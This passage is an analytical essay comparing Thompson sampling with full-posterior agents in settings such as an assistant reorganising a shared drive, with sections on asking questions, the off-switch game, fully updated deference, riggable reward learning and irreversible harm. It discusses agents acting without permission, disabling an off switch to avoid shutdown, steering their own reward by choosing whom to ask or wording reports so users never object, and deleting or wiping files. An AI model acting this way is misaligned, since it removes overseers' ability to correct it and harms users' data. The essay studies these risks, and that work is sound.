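Now suppose the assistant knows that short briefings are useful 60% of the time and knows nothing about long ones, so their expected rate is 50%. With one morning left, it should send a short briefing. With four mornings left, a full-posterior agent that plans ahead will start with a long one. It can then send more long briefings if the first is useful, or switch to short ones if it isn't. This plan yields 2.43 useful briefings on average, against 2.40 for sending four short ones. With three mornings left, starting with a long briefing yields 1.78 on average, against 1.80 for sending three short ones, so the assistant should send short ones.

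The sampling agent has a 40% chance of drawing a rate above 60% for long briefings and therefore sending a long one first, whether it has four mornings left or only one. Over four mornings it averages 2.33 useful briefings, fewer than the 2.40 expected from always sending short ones. Over a very long run it does better than that policy, because its average approaches 0.68 useful briefings a day instead of 0.60. An assistant told the true rate on the first day could also expect 0.68.

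Planning of this kind soon requires too much computation, though simple bandit problems allow shortcuts. If the options are unrelated and the agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate, it can compute a score for each option separately, called the Gittins index, and choosing the option with the highest score is exactly optimal. This result doesn't hold for most more complex problems.

Even a perfect planner can end up with the wrong option if it discounts the future. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) cites a 1974 result by Michael Rothschild showing that such a planner eventually settles on a single option, which may not be the best one. By its own standards, the planner is right to stop experimenting, because the expected benefit of another experiment eventually becomes too small to justify the reward it would give up. But someone who cares equally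 about all future rounds would want it to keep looking.

Qu and colleagues also built a planner without discounting, which minimises the sum of squared expected losses over all rounds. In their simulations, it had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. They attribute this to Thompson sampling exploring whenever the agent is unsure which option is best, while the planner explores only when earning reward conflicts with learning. If one option has an expected reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other an expected reward of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first is better for both reward and learning, yet Thompson sampling picks the second about 42% of the time. Reducing its exploration by a constant factor isn't a safe fix, because Qu and colleagues prove that in their formulation any factor other than one leads the agent, under some prior, to commit fully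 to one option while the other might still be better.

Thompson sampling also never takes actions that are useful only for the information they reveal, and asking a person what they want is often such an action. In an example from Russo and colleagues, exactly one of k ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, while a special action gives a smaller reward whose size identifies the rewarding action. The special action isn't best under any hypothesis, so the sampling agent never takes it. With a hundred ordinary actions, it makes about fifty wrong guesses on average. An agent that took the special action would identify the right one in one round.

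### The square-root bound on regret

The standard result says that with A actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most of order

√(A · T)

Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore only doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average loss per round halves. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) credits Agrawal and Goyal with an early version of the bound that had an extra logarithmic factor, and Bubeck and Liu with removing that factor.

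Roughly, the square root comes from chance variation in the rewards. If an agent tries each action about T/A times, this variation hides any difference in average reward smaller than about √(A/T). An agent that misses a difference that small in every round loses at most T · √(A/T) in total reward, which is √(A · T). When the difference is larger, more reward is lost per mistake, but the agent detects the difference sooner.

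Russo and Van Roy's own proof says more about why drawing from the posterior works. They define an information ratio for each round:

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about which action is best)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost per bit of learning. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. The regret in a round is then at most √(Γ × information gained). The total information can't exceed H, the entropy of the best action, which measures how unsure the agent was at the start. For a given total, the bound is largest when the information arrives evenly, at H/T per round. Adding up T rounds gives

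expected regret ≤ √(Γ · H · T)

Thompson sampling keeps the ratio low because it only takes actions that might be best. If its expected loss in a round is large, its posterior must still be spread over actions with very different rewards, and trying those actions will soon distinguish them.

For A unrelated actions, this bound is √(A · H · T / 2), with H measured in natural units. If the assistant initially thinks the two formats are equally likely to be best, its expected loss is at most about 26 useful briefings over a thousand mornings. If it starts out 95% sure, and that confidence is justified, the limit is about 14. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the approach to problems with infinitely many actions, though its result for yes-or-no responses that follow a logistic curve relies on a conjecture supported only by computations.

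These guarantees are averages over the prior, so they depend on the prior fairly describing the cases the agent will meet. They also depend on the agent observing the rewards it is trying to increase, on preferences staying fixed, and on no action doing permanent damage. If the reader's taste drifts, for instance, no method can guarantee that regret per round will shrink to zero, though Russo and colleagues suggest giving old reactions less weight.

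People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to score either one. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, prove regret bounds for this kind of feedback. Their agent attempts a task twice and asks a person to compare the attempts only when randomly drawn reward functions disagree enough about them. Earlier methods had good regret bounds but needed impractical amounts of computation even in small worlds. Wu and Sun add random noise to the estimated reward function. The result is still an ordinary reward function, so standard planning methods can handle it. This takes less computation than planning in order to learn or searching a whole set of hypotheses, but not less than simple averaging, since the mean reward function is just as easy to plan for.

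### Optimism instead of random draws

Upper-confidence-bound rules explore without randomness. They score each action at the highest value that the evidence makes plausible and pick the highest score. A common version, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

score = average reward so far + √(2 · log t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far and N is how often the agent has tried the action. An action that the agent has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks with use. In effect this is the opposite of the worst-case rule, because it judges each action by the most favourable plausible hypothesis. The regret guarantees are similar to those for Thompson sampling, and some proofs carry over from one to the other.

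In practice, how Thompson sampling compares with upper-confidence rules depends on tuning. Russo and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows 100 items out of 1,000. Thompson sampling had a total regret of 72, against 1,223 for a standard upper-confidence rule, which in effect assumes that all 100 items are as attractive as they could plausibly be. Shrinking that rule's uncertainty bonus to a twentieth of its usual size cut its regret to 115. With 10 items out of 50, a tuned upper-confidence rule did better than Thompson sampling, with a regret of 160 against 183.

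### Holding one hypothesis until the task is finished

In a bandit problem, the reward for each choice doesn't depend on earlier choices, so sampling a new hypothesis every round does no harm. But many tasks produce value only after a long series of steps. Suppose an assistant has to reorganise a shared drive, and the user is equally likely to want it arranged by client or by year. Each arrangement takes ten consecutive steps, a half-finished one is worthless, and the assistant gets no feedback until the end.

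If the assistant draws a new reading at every step, it finishes an arrangement in ten steps only if the nine later draws all match the first. The chance of that is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%, and the chance of finishing the arrangement the user wants is half that. If it kept trying, the assistant would need 1,023 steps on average to complete one of the two arrangements. An assistant that keeps its first draw always finishes in ten steps, and half the time it completes the arrangement the user wants.

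*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses an algorithm that holds its draws in this way. Malcolm Strens proposed the algorithm in 2000, and it is usually called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. Before each fixed-length episode, the agent draws one complete model of the environment, including the rewards, and computes the best plan for that model. It follows the plan until the episode ends, then updates its posterior with everything it saw.

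Osband and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of order τ · S · √(A · T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. The proof uses the fact that the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution, given what the agent has seen so far. The best achievable value in the true environment therefore equals, on average, the value that the agent's plan would have in its sampled model. Expected regret is then the average gap between the value the agent expected from its plan and the value it got. A large gap means the sampled model was wrong about places the agent visited, and those visits provide the data to correct it.

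One test of posterior sampling used RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a current flowing left. Swimming left always works and earns a small reward at the left-hand end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right-hand end is much larger. Over 10,000 steps, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69, against 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm based on upper confidence bounds. When the environment never reset, the figures were 106 and 3,640. Without resets there are no natural episodes, so the agent drew a new model whenever its visits to some combination of state and action had doubled, which made draws less frequent as evidence accumulated.

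How long an agent should act on one sampled hypothesis before resampling depends on the task. If it resamples too soon, it abandons plans before it can learn or achieve anything from them, and if it waits too long, it keeps following a hypothesis that the evidence has already made unlikely. For an assistant, a sensible minimum is probably the time needed to finish something that has value by itself.

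### Why averaging keeps an agent on course

A full-posterior agent doesn't need a holding time. It plans for a single reward function, the posterior mean, so it acts as if it were certain of one slightly unusual set of preferences. If a plan is optimal for a fixed reward function, the rest of the plan is still optimal after the first step, so the agent has no reason to undo its work until new evidence changes the probabilities.

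In the shared drive example, suppose finishing the right arrangement is worth 10, finishing the wrong one is worth 0, and each step subtracts 0.1. At the outset, both plans have an expected value of 4. After three steps of sorting by client, finishing that arrangement has an expected value of 5 − 0.7 = 4.3, while starting again by year is still worth 4. The agent therefore carries on, and its preference for doing so grows with every step. If a message from the user lowers the probability of "by client" below 48.5% at this point, the agent switches. An agent that samples a new hypothesis at every step has a 50% chance of switching at the next step, even without new evidence.

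The full-posterior agent acts coherently, but in this example it still finishes the wrong arrangement half the time, as does the agent that holds its first draw. The agent that holds its draw, however, is consistent only within an episode. If the reorganisation runs as a nightly job and users never comment, a fresh draw each night will reverse the existing arrangement on about half of all nights. The full-posterior agent will choose one arrangement and keep it. Osband and colleagues analyse episodes that begin from a reset environment, with no earlier work to undo, whereas each nightly job starts with the files where the last one put them.

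### Deriving the rule from uncertainty about the policy

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, argue that Thompson sampling is more than a convenient approximation. Their starting point is an agent that can't compute the single best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. It does know the best policy for each hypothesis θ. They treat the agent's next action as an unknown quantity, like any other in Bayesian statistics, and average over the hypotheses:

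P(next action | past) = Σ P(next action | θ, past) · P(θ | past)

with the sum running over θ. Sampling an action from this distribution is the same as drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

If past actions counted as ordinary evidence, an assistant that had drawn "by client" and moved one folder would treat the move as proof that the user wanted the drive sorted by client. It would then stick to its first guess forever. Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating the agent's actions as interventions, meaning events the agent itself caused. The agent updates its beliefs on what it observes after acting, but not on the fact that it acted. The assistant's posterior therefore stays at 50% until the user reacts. The assistant would also keep switching between the two arrangements, because Ortega and Braun's agent samples at every time step.

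The derivation shows that sampling follows naturally from describing one's behaviour with a probability distribution, but not that an agent should act on a draw from that distribution. A forecaster who is unsure whether it will rain can report a probability, but still has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The derivation is more persuasive as advice for agents that can't feasibly work out the best action. Ortega and Braun add that a planner has to commit to a complete policy before seeing any evidence that its model is any good.

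They also describe two conditions under which the sampling agent's behaviour converges on the best policy, provided that one of its hypotheses is true. The agent must be able to recover from early mistakes, and hypotheses that predict the same observations in the long run must imply the same actions. The second condition is a serious restriction for human values. As the work on partial identifiability showed, two interpretations of what someone wants can predict identical feedback but imply different actions. A sampling agent that keeps redrawing would then alternate between them indefinitely.

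### Many copies drawing different hypotheses

Companies often run many copies of an agent at once, and the copies can share what they learn. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) say that efficient joint exploration requires agents to use new data as it arrives, carry through experiments that take several steps, and divide the possible experiments among themselves.

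Simple methods fail at least one of these. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy place agents in the middle of a chain of 100 positions, with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other. The agents don't know which end is which until one of them reaches an end, and then they all know. Agents that sampled a new hypothesis at every step drifted back and forth, and adding more agents didn't help. In another problem, each agent chooses one of ten paths and learns its reward only at the end. Agents using an upper-confidence rule had the same beliefs, so they all took the same path. It took 100,000 of them to match the average regret of 100 sampling agents.

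The proposed solution is seed sampling. Each agent draws a random seed z once and keeps it, while all the agents update a shared posterior. In the simplest version, an agent's current hypothesis is

μ + D · z

where μ is the current posterior mean and D reflects how uncertain the posterior still is. Because their seeds differ, the agents explore in different directions. Each keeps to its own direction unless data gives it a reason to change, and as D shrinks they all converge on μ. On a harder problem, in which 10,000 agents searched a random network for the most rewarding route, the upper-confidence agents had about 50% more regret than the seed-sampling agents, and agents that redrew at every step had 191% more.

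In all these simulations the agents follow separate paths, so one agent's choice never interferes with another's. If a hundred copies of an assistant work on the same shared drive, about fifty will sort it by client and fifty by year, and they will undo each other's work more persistently if each keeps its sample. Giving all copies on the same drive the same seed would prevent this, and copies on other drives could still try something different.

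Copies that act on the full posterior agree without any such arrangement if they have the same evidence and break ties the same way. They will also make the same mistake if the shared posterior is wrong. If they look only one step ahead, they will collect mostly the same information too, like the upper-confidence agents that all took one path. Copies that plan jointly could divide up the experiments, but that requires even more computation than planning for a single agent.

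## Asking questions and accepting correction

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can often ask. Suppose the assistant with the shared drive full of old project files can find out which of the three readings is right before it touches anything. The user answers truthfully, and the interruption costs 1. The best action scores 10 under reading 1, 10 under reading 2 and 5 under reading 3, so asking first is worth

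0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 8.5

Archiving, the best choice without an answer, is worth 7.1. A full-posterior agent that counts questions among its options will therefore ask.

The sampling agent never asks. If it draws reading 1, deleting scores 10 and asking first scores 9. Under reading 2, archiving scores 10 and asking first scores 9. Under reading 3, acting without asking scores 5 and asking first scores 4. Whichever reading it draws, it treats that reading as true and expects the user to confirm it, so asking only lowers its expected score by 1. The most-likely-hypothesis agent never asks either, for the same reason. Yet the sampling agent has much more to gain from an answer than the full-posterior agent does, because without one its expected value is −9.16.

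### What an answer is worth

Before subtracting its cost, a truthful and complete answer is worth

Σᵢ pᵢ · maxₐ Rᵢ(a) − maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · Rᵢ(a)

The value of an answer is the average of the best scores under each hypothesis minus the best average score. On the shared drive it is 9.5 − 7.1 = 2.4, which is the most score the full-posterior agent would give up to get an answer. With only one hypothesis, the two terms are equal and an answer has no value. Adding the ninety-day recycle bin, which has an average score of 8.2, cuts the value of an answer to 1.3, because an agent with a good compromise available has less need to ask.

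An agent that uses the full posterior will ask questions only if it also looks two steps ahead and keeps the hypotheses separate until the answer arrives. Ramachandran and Amir's shortcut of planning for the mean reward function assumes that the posterior stays fixed. The mean is a single reward function, and an agent that treats it as settled has no more reason to ask than the sampling agent does.

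*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the conditions for the general result, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule can't expect to do worse by getting free information before it chooses, as long as the information doesn't change its options or its utility function. Roughly, this holds because the agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway.

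Cautious rules can break the first condition. As Neth explains, agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes turn down even free information, because it might mislead them. On the shared drive, an agent following the worst-case rule won't give up 1 point for a truthful answer, because archiving scores at least 5 under every reading, while asking can end with a score of 4. An agent following a rule that penalises disagreement does ask, however heavy the penalty, because the scores for asking vary less across the readings than those for archiving (a standard deviation of 1.5 against 1.9). Cautious rules can therefore differ on whether to consult anyone.

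### A bandit with invisible rewards

In ordinary bandit problems, a sampling agent learns enough over many rounds, even though it doesn't deliberately seek information. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) shows that this doesn't hold when the agent can learn about someone's preferences only by asking questions that carry a penalty.

In their beta-Bernoulli alignment bandit, the agent has N ordinary actions. Each produces outcome 1 with some fixed probability φ, and outcome 0 otherwise. The person has a preference θ for each action, between 0 and 1, and the action's expected reward is

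φ · θ + (1 − φ) · (1 − θ)

An action that usually produces outcome 1 is good if the person likes that outcome and bad if they don't. With φ = 0.9, for example, the expected reward is 0.74 if θ = 0.8 and 0.26 if θ = 0.2. The agent sees outcomes but not rewards. It can also use a round to ask about one action, which carries a penalty of 1 and gets a "yes" with probability θ. At the start, all values of φ and θ are equally likely.

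Ordinary actions never have a negative expected reward, and a question always has a reward of −1, so a question is never the best action. An agent using Thompson sampling therefore never asks, and its beliefs about θ never change. Without learning about θ, it expects a reward of exactly ½ from every ordinary action, however much it learns about φ. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time. With sixteen actions, the best one is worth about 0.80 on average, so the agent loses about 0.3 per round.

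Jeon and Van Roy also say that the agent chooses among the ordinary actions uniformly at random. That seems to be exactly true only for two actions, or as an average over possible histories. If an agent with three actions learns that the first is a coin toss and the other two always produce outcome 1, it will pick the first a quarter of the time. The linear regret doesn't depend on this detail.

The paper proves a similar failure for "explore then exploit" agents, which first gather information without regard to the reward they lose and then act on what they have learned. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to collecting human feedback on a language model before deploying it. However long the exploration lasts, there is some chance that it misses the best action, in which case the agent loses reward in every later round. But the proof assumes an exploration phase of fixed length, and a designer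 who knows how long the agent will run can choose that length accordingly. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study a similar problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent can give up some reward to see how much its last action earned. They note that the optimal strategy is to do this for a while and then stop altogether, because the value of an observation only falls as the remaining time runs out. They put the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds at order T^(2/3), which grows much more slowly than T.

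### Information-directed sampling

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) introduces the rule that succeeds in this bandit. Information-directed sampling chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise the information ratio, which is squared expected regret divided by information gained. It can therefore choose an action that is certainly not the best, if that action is informative enough. Randomising between at most two actions is always enough to achieve the minimum.

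Suppose the assistant faces the same kind of shared drive every week, for the same user, and can use a week's turn to ask instead of acting. Compared with knowing the right reading, archiving loses 2.4 and asking loses 10.5. Archiving teaches it nothing, and asking settles which action is best. If it asks with probability q, the ratio is proportional to

(2.4 + 8.1q)² / q

This is smallest at q = 2.4/8.1, or about 30%. The assistant thus randomizes between archiving and asking, and it uses all three readings to set the odds instead of sampling one reading and acting as if it were true.

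The example also shows a weakness of the rule, which ignores how many weeks are left. A full-posterior agent that plans ahead would ask at once if at least four more weeks remained, and wouldn't use its turn to ask in the final week. The information-directed agent has a 30% chance of asking in either case. Russo and Van Roy present their rule as a substitute for full planning.

Another danger is asking about things that don't matter. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display all its products and let a customer pick a favourite. Showing everything is always best. Yet a system that gets a bonus for learning about every preference may keep removing the customer's favourite products to find out what they would choose instead. Russo and Van Roy's rule avoids this by counting only information about which action is best. Jeon and Van Roy's version counts information about all the unknowns,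 but divides the squared regret by that information.

For that version, Jeon and Van Roy prove that expected regret is at most

√(33 · ln(4T)) · (A · T)^(3/4)

where A counts both actions and questions. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The constants are loose, though. With sixteen actions and sixteen questions, the bound drops below Thompson sampling's loss of 0.3 per round only after about four trillion rounds.

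In simulations with sixteen actions, averaged over ten random problems, the rule's regret was well below its bound and grew roughly as the square root of time. Jeon and Van Roy compared the rule with two explore-then-exploit agents. One tried each action and each question 100 times, over 3,200 rounds, and the other tried each 500 times, over 16,000 rounds. Both still often failed to identify the best action. The experiment did not include Thompson sampling, so the only evidence against Thompson sampling here is the proof.

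### Giving the sampling agent a separate rule for questions

The impossibility result depends heavily on how the problem treats questions. Asking takes a turn that could go to an ordinary action, always scores worse than an ordinary action, and is the only way to learn the person's preferences. If the person also reacted to ordinary actions, as the newsletter reader did by marking briefings useful or not, Thompson sampling would learn from those reactions without ever asking.

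A designer can also take the decision to ask away from the sampled hypothesis. Krueger and colleagues remark that Thompson sampling "cannot tell us when to query", and combine it with separate rules that can. Their agent draws a reward function for each episode and plans for it, while a second calculation decides how often to pay for observations of a given action in a given state:

number of observations = k · (episodes left) · (value of information) / (cost)

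Here k sets how eager the agent is to ask questions. The agent estimates the value of information by comparing how well it would do with and without knowing that reward, averaged over its beliefs. This avoids wasted questions that a simpler rule wouldn't prevent. In chess, for instance, every game passes through the starting position, so learning how good that position is can't improve any decision.

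Such an agent samples one hypothesis when it acts and uses the full posterior when it decides whether to ask. This seems sensible, but it means accepting that the agent needs the full posterior to decide when to ask questions. The agent also has to look more than one observation ahead. A single observation rarely changes which action looks best, so an agent that considers only the value of the next one will stop asking too early.

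*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out that an agent in this kind of problem should never ask to see rewards if the penalty for asking is large compared with what it can earn, and should always ask if the penalty is very small. Between these extremes, *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that regret stays linear until the agent has asked enough. Continuing to ask unnecessary questions at any fixed penalty also makes regret linear, so an assistant that checks in every ten minutes forever has a problem too, though a more benign one.

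### The off switch as a question

Letting someone stop an action is a way of asking about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot considering one action worth U to a person. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of whichever is better in each case. Without waiting, the robot has to choose on its current beliefs. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

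Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. It is again the value of information, here for a choice between two actions.

Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the full-posterior agent's incentive to wait is 4. A sampling agent expects 10 from either acting or waiting if it draws the good hypothesis, and 0 from either stopping or waiting if it draws the bad one, so its incentive to wait is 0 in both cases.

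An agent with no incentive to defer is indifferent between waiting and acting, so a small drawback to waiting or a small doubt about the person's judgment can lead it to act without permission. In the example, suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e to the full-posterior agent, so it still waits if the person errs less than 40% of the time. If e is above zero, the sampling agent acts without permission whenever it draws the good hypothesis. It draws that hypothesis 60% of the time, and the action is harmful in 40% of those cases, so the chance of harm is 24%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the corresponding result that a robot certain of the reward waits only for a perfectly rational person.

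More uncertainty gives a robot a stronger incentive to defer, but designers can't simply maximize uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how uncertain the robot was and found that it produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. With more uncertainty than that, it deferred more and was less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

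### When deferring stops being worthwhile

The full-posterior agent's incentive to ask can be fragile. In an example from Neth, a robot called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking permission has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, booking without asking has the higher expected value by Rob's estimate.

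Neth distinguishes between learning and deferring. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening could never lower its expected score. But if 2% of her answers were misleading, Rob would make the booking regardless of what she said. A theorem about the value of information guarantees that an agent is willing to listen, but not that it will let someone stop it.

An assistant also has less reason to defer when it and the user each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with a script that deletes files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which one the script is for. Running an older script on the newer system does little damage, but running a newer script on the older system crashes the computer. Always waiting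 for permission is worth 1 on average, while running older scripts at once and waiting only with newer ones is worth 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, and both of them benefit on average. The assistant loses nothing by always waiting if it can tell the user everything it has observed, and it has no need to wait if the user can tell it everything instead.

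The person's message also has to be able to change the agent's mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot helping a person build one of two block structures. At one point, two placements are equally good for the first structure, but only one of them is good for the second. If the robot treats the person as if they were building alone, seeing the placement that suits both structures can at most double its odds on the second. A robot that began more than two-thirds sure of the first structure will therefore build it whatever the person does. If it started at 70%, it ends at about 54%, so a sampling agent would at least build the second structure 46% of the time when the person wants it. The better remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it, so that a single placement can show which structure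 the person wants.

### Fully updated deference

Even when answers are reliable, the incentive fades as the agent learns. If the probability that the action gains 10 rises from 0.6 to 0.99, Δ falls from 4 to 0.1. michaelcohen (2023) argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that caution therefore comes from expecting to learn rather than from uncertainty itself. An agent that is only 60% sure but expects to learn nothing more has no reason to wait, so it acts on the average payoff.

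Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. In its example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be right and believes that people know which one is. The AI begins to act on the first function and sees its programmers moving to shut it down. It concludes that the first is wrong and splits its belief equally between the other two. If its best compromise between those two would score 5, and people left to themselves would score 6 under whichever is right, shutting down looks better than carrying on. But the AI may also be able to avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows the right function, and then score 10.

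Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. In their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that MIRI raised the objection in reply to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which favours building AI that is uncertain about human preferences.

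How much the objection matters depends on what the agent ends up believing. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah says he doesn't find it very compelling, because an agent whose hypotheses included the truth and who interpreted evidence correctly would end up doing what people want, even though they couldn't switch it off. Shah's worry is that both conditions are hard to meet. He seems right about where the problem lies, but much of the objection still stands. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the agent's hypotheses or its interpretation of evidence are wrong, and a confidently mistaken agent has little incentive to leave the switch working. In the example above, an agent whose credence is 0.99 when it should be 0.6 won't give up 0.2 for an answer that is really worth much more.

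### Influencing the answer

All these calculations treat an answer as evidence about preferences that are already fixed. But an agent has a reason to seek a convenient answer if it can affect what it hears and its design makes the answer itself the standard of success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker scores 10 and succeeding as a doctor scores 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so took 1 off the score, because the total would still be 9 instead of 1.

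A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that asking questions just reveals those facts. Ordinary Bayesian learning about fixed preferences is uninfluenceable. The agent may expect its beliefs to change, but not in a direction it chooses.

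Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem, where the mother's answer counted as correct. When the agent could already predict that she would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because only her actual answer would change its reward function. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking and went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own half-and-half reward function, but its true score was −0.1.

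Their remedy is to define the right reward function by the answer people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can still pester or mislead people, but it learns nothing about that hypothetical answer by doing so. In the second test, this agent went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9. The remedy makes learning less flexible, because designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

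A sampling agent has less reason to manipulate answers if it plans only until its next draw, because the answers won't affect anything it is currently trying to achieve. That protection disappears if it plans beyond that draw. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones. For example, an assistant that has drawn "the user has no use for the files" and cares about the drive's state next month would want its later draws to agree. It could arrange that by wording its reports so that the user never objects.

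## Mathematical results on irreversible harm

The regret bounds for Thompson sampling assume that no action does permanent damage. Without that assumption, an agent can't count on using what it learned from a bad outcome to make up for it later.

A sampling agent can cause a disaster by ignoring a risk it has already recognized. On the shared drive, it may draw "the user has no use for the files" and delete them, even though it thinks there is a 10% chance that they are legal records. It can also cause a disaster by acting on an unlikely hypothesis. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the reading that the user wants the whole drive wiped, including current projects. An agent that draws this reading will wipe the drive, even though doing so would be ruinous under every other reading.

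### How rare draws add up

If the assistant draws a new reading every day and nothing it sees changes its probabilities, the chance that it wipes the drive at least once in a hundred days is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance is the same if a hundred copies of the assistant each draw once. Ecoffet and Lehman's worry about fringe theories rests on this arithmetic.

Drawing less often helps if every draw concerns the same drive. An assistant that keeps one draw for the whole hundred days has a 1% chance of wiping it. If a hundred copies work on separate drives, a shared seed also cuts the chance of any wipe to 1%, but a bad draw then wipes all hundred drives, so the expected number of wiped drives is still one.

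Evidence against the rare reading limits the long-run risk only if it arrives fast enough. If the reading's probability starts at 1% and halves after every draw, the total chance of a wipe stays below 2%, however many draws the agent makes. If the probability instead falls to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total chance is only about 5% after a hundred draws, but the agent is certain to wipe the drive eventually.

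### When a full-posterior agent takes the same risk

Suppose an action gains G over the best alternative if a hypothesis with probability p is true, and loses L if it is false. The full-posterior agent takes the action only if

p · G > (1 − p) · L

At p = 1%, the agent wipes the drive only if G is more than 99 times L. If a wanted wipe is worth 10, the loss from an unwanted wipe must be less than about 0.1. With any sensible scores, the agent never wipes the drive, however many days pass or copies run.

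This protection depends on the scores. If a wanted wipe scores 100,000 under the rare reading and an unwanted one scores −1,000, the full-posterior agent wipes the drive every time. The sampling agent doesn't take the size of the scores into account, so its risk stays at 1% per draw.

Averaging gives less protection when an action is harmful only under an unlikely hypothesis. In the earlier case, the legal-records reading had a probability of 1%, and deleting scored 4 points more than archiving under the other reading. The full-posterior agent will keep the files only if destroying legal records scores more than 99 × 4 = 396 points below archiving them, which means a score below −391. The designer had scored it at −200, so the agent deletes the files. Over a hundred such drives, each with an independent 1% chance of holding legal records, the full-posterior agent has a 63% chance of destroying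 at least one set, and the sampling agent's chance is almost the same.

### Long-run optimality and traps

A trap is a situation from which an agent can't recover. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a sampling agent in environments that may contain traps. The agent's hypotheses are complete environments, including the rewards, and the true environment is among them. The agent acts on each sampled hypothesis for an "effective horizon", a period long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward. The environment never has to reset.

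Leike and colleagues prove a form of asymptotic optimality, in which the expected gap in value between the best policy and the agent's own policy shrinks to zero. The result requires the agent to observe its rewards, which most assistants don't. It also gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to predict how long the agent will behave badly.

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent's policy with the best one available from its current situation. An assistant that has destroyed the only copy of some records therefore counts as optimal again once it makes the best of what is left. Leike and colleagues themselves say that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all of them, in case one contains "hidden treasure".

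Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with one that acted well from the beginning. Leike and colleagues show that the sampling agent's average regret per step goes to zero, but they have to assume recoverability, which rules out irreversible harm. Recoverability means that however badly the agent has behaved so far, the best value it can still achieve must approach what it would have been if the agent had acted optimally throughout.

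In another example, the agent may never stop making mistakes. A path to a higher reward might unlock at some unknown future time, or never. Each failed attempt rules out only the unlocking times up to that point, so the agent keeps trying. The probability of an attempt at any given moment approaches zero, but the number of attempts has no limit. If every attempt carried the same small risk of permanent harm, such harm would eventually be certain.

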